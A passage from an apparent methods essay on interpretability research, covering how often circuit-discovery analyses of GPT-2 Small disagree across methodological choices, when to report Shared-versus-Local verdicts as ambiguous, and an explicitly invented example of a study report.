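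Two careful researchers can study the same model with the same software and report different circuits. Mahale measured how often this happens when GPT-2 Small is given the task of choosing between two names. The study combined published options for seven methodological choices, including the search method, the replacement for an ablated signal and the metric used to score circuits. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to summarize each circuit in a short statement about which layers it mostly used and how many components it included.

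Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the circuits) was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mostly in the late layers. Readers of these two statements would look for the mechanism in different parts of the model.

Mahale then calculated how often the statements would differ if researchers agreed on some of the choices:

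| What the two analyses have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |
| Replacement for ablated signals | 70.1% |
| Scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The seed had almost no effect on the statement, so repeating the analysis with new seeds would have made the result look more stable than it was. Of the seven choices, agreeing on the metric reduced disagreement the most, but more than half of the pairs still disagreed. Under these methods, circuit size was an outcome of the analysis, so researchers could not agree on it beforehand.

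The percentages depend on the options in the grid, how the rule words its statements, and which analyses survived. A threshold removed 77.9% of the combinations that used one metric but only 0.3% of those that used another, and the second metric accounted for just over half of the remaining circuits. The study covers one small model and one task. The circuits were still informative, since at a fixed size their statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

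Mahale proposes that researchers list the defensible analyses in advance and report the share that support the most common conclusion. Even the most lenient standard in the study requires 80% agreement, about twice what the circuits achieved. Researchers could apply the same calculation to a verdict of Shared or Local. A full grid for Ma and colleagues' comparison would vary the coding penalties, the rank of the code, the layer and the type of encoder, as well as the definition of the signature.

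Lu and colleagues separate support and query data, but this kind of variation remains. In an appendix experiment, half of the 5,760 orderings of their selection criteria still led to the selection of equally good rules.

### When the verdict should be "ambiguous"

Ma and colleagues recommend reporting a result as "ambiguous" when the gap between two organisations is smaller than the variation between seeds or the effect of the coding choices. They report a gain of 0.204 nats across seeds, with a spread of 0.036. The gains on Qwen and Llama are at least six times that spread, so variation between seeds does not justify a verdict of "ambiguous". But the sweep of coding weights is missing, so a reader cannot tell whether the verdict should be "Shared" or "ambiguous".

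Their procedure also calls for an ambiguity margin fixed in advance, but they do not give its value. In the blind test on 16 small transformers, they assigned every model to one of the four classes, including the Local model they wrongly labelled Shared. Allowing abstention might have prevented that error.

Abstention can also make a weak test look accurate. A procedure that called every model ambiguous would have a false-Shared rate of zero. Suppose a margin of 0.07 nats, about twice the spread between seeds, had changed the one false-Shared verdict and three correct verdicts to "ambiguous". The test would have had no false-Shared errors, but only 12 of the 16 models would have had a definite label. A report should therefore give both the error rate and the fraction of models that received a definite label. The researchers should also choose the margin on one set of models and test it on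 another. Otherwise, they could pick a value just large enough to remove the known errors.

### A model report

This example describes an imagined study of a language model that reads how many coins are in a box. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation bank | The researchers fitted the code on "double", "add three", "compare with a second box" and "verify a stated number". They held out "subtract one" and "is it even?". All prompts were in English, with numbers from 0 to 30. |
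| Rivals | One shared state; a private copy for each operation; a gated mixture; distributed parts; two interchangeable shared states. |
| Settings fixed beforehand | Layer 14, at the last token before the request. A linear code with at most four entries. A distortion limit of 0.05 nats for each operation and an ambiguity margin of 0.05 nats. A grid of 36 analyses (three penalties, four definitions of the signature and three seeds), and 20 randomised copies of the model. |
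| Result: prediction | Shared met the distortion limit on all six operations. In the main analysis, its description was 0.12 nats shorter than that of Local, its closest rival. It led by more than the margin in 31 of the 36 analyses, and the other five were ambiguous. The lead was smaller in every randomised copy (p = 0.048). |
| Result: control | Transplants gave the donor's answer in 91% of trials on fitted operations and 86% on held-out ones, compared with 7% for matched random donors. |
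| Result: natural use | The researchers changed the number in the prompt and blocked the model's own connections from the layer-14 state. This removed at least 80% of the effect on five operations, whether the number rose or fell, but only 12% on "is it even?". Equally large blocks elsewhere removed at most 6%. |
| Claim | The model uses the layer-14 state for five of the six operations tested. The study does not establish that these five operations read the same copy of the number. |
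| Surviving alternatives | The state may contain separate copies that always change together. "Is it even?" may use another state, or it may have a spare route that took over during the block. The study did not test larger numbers or other languages. |
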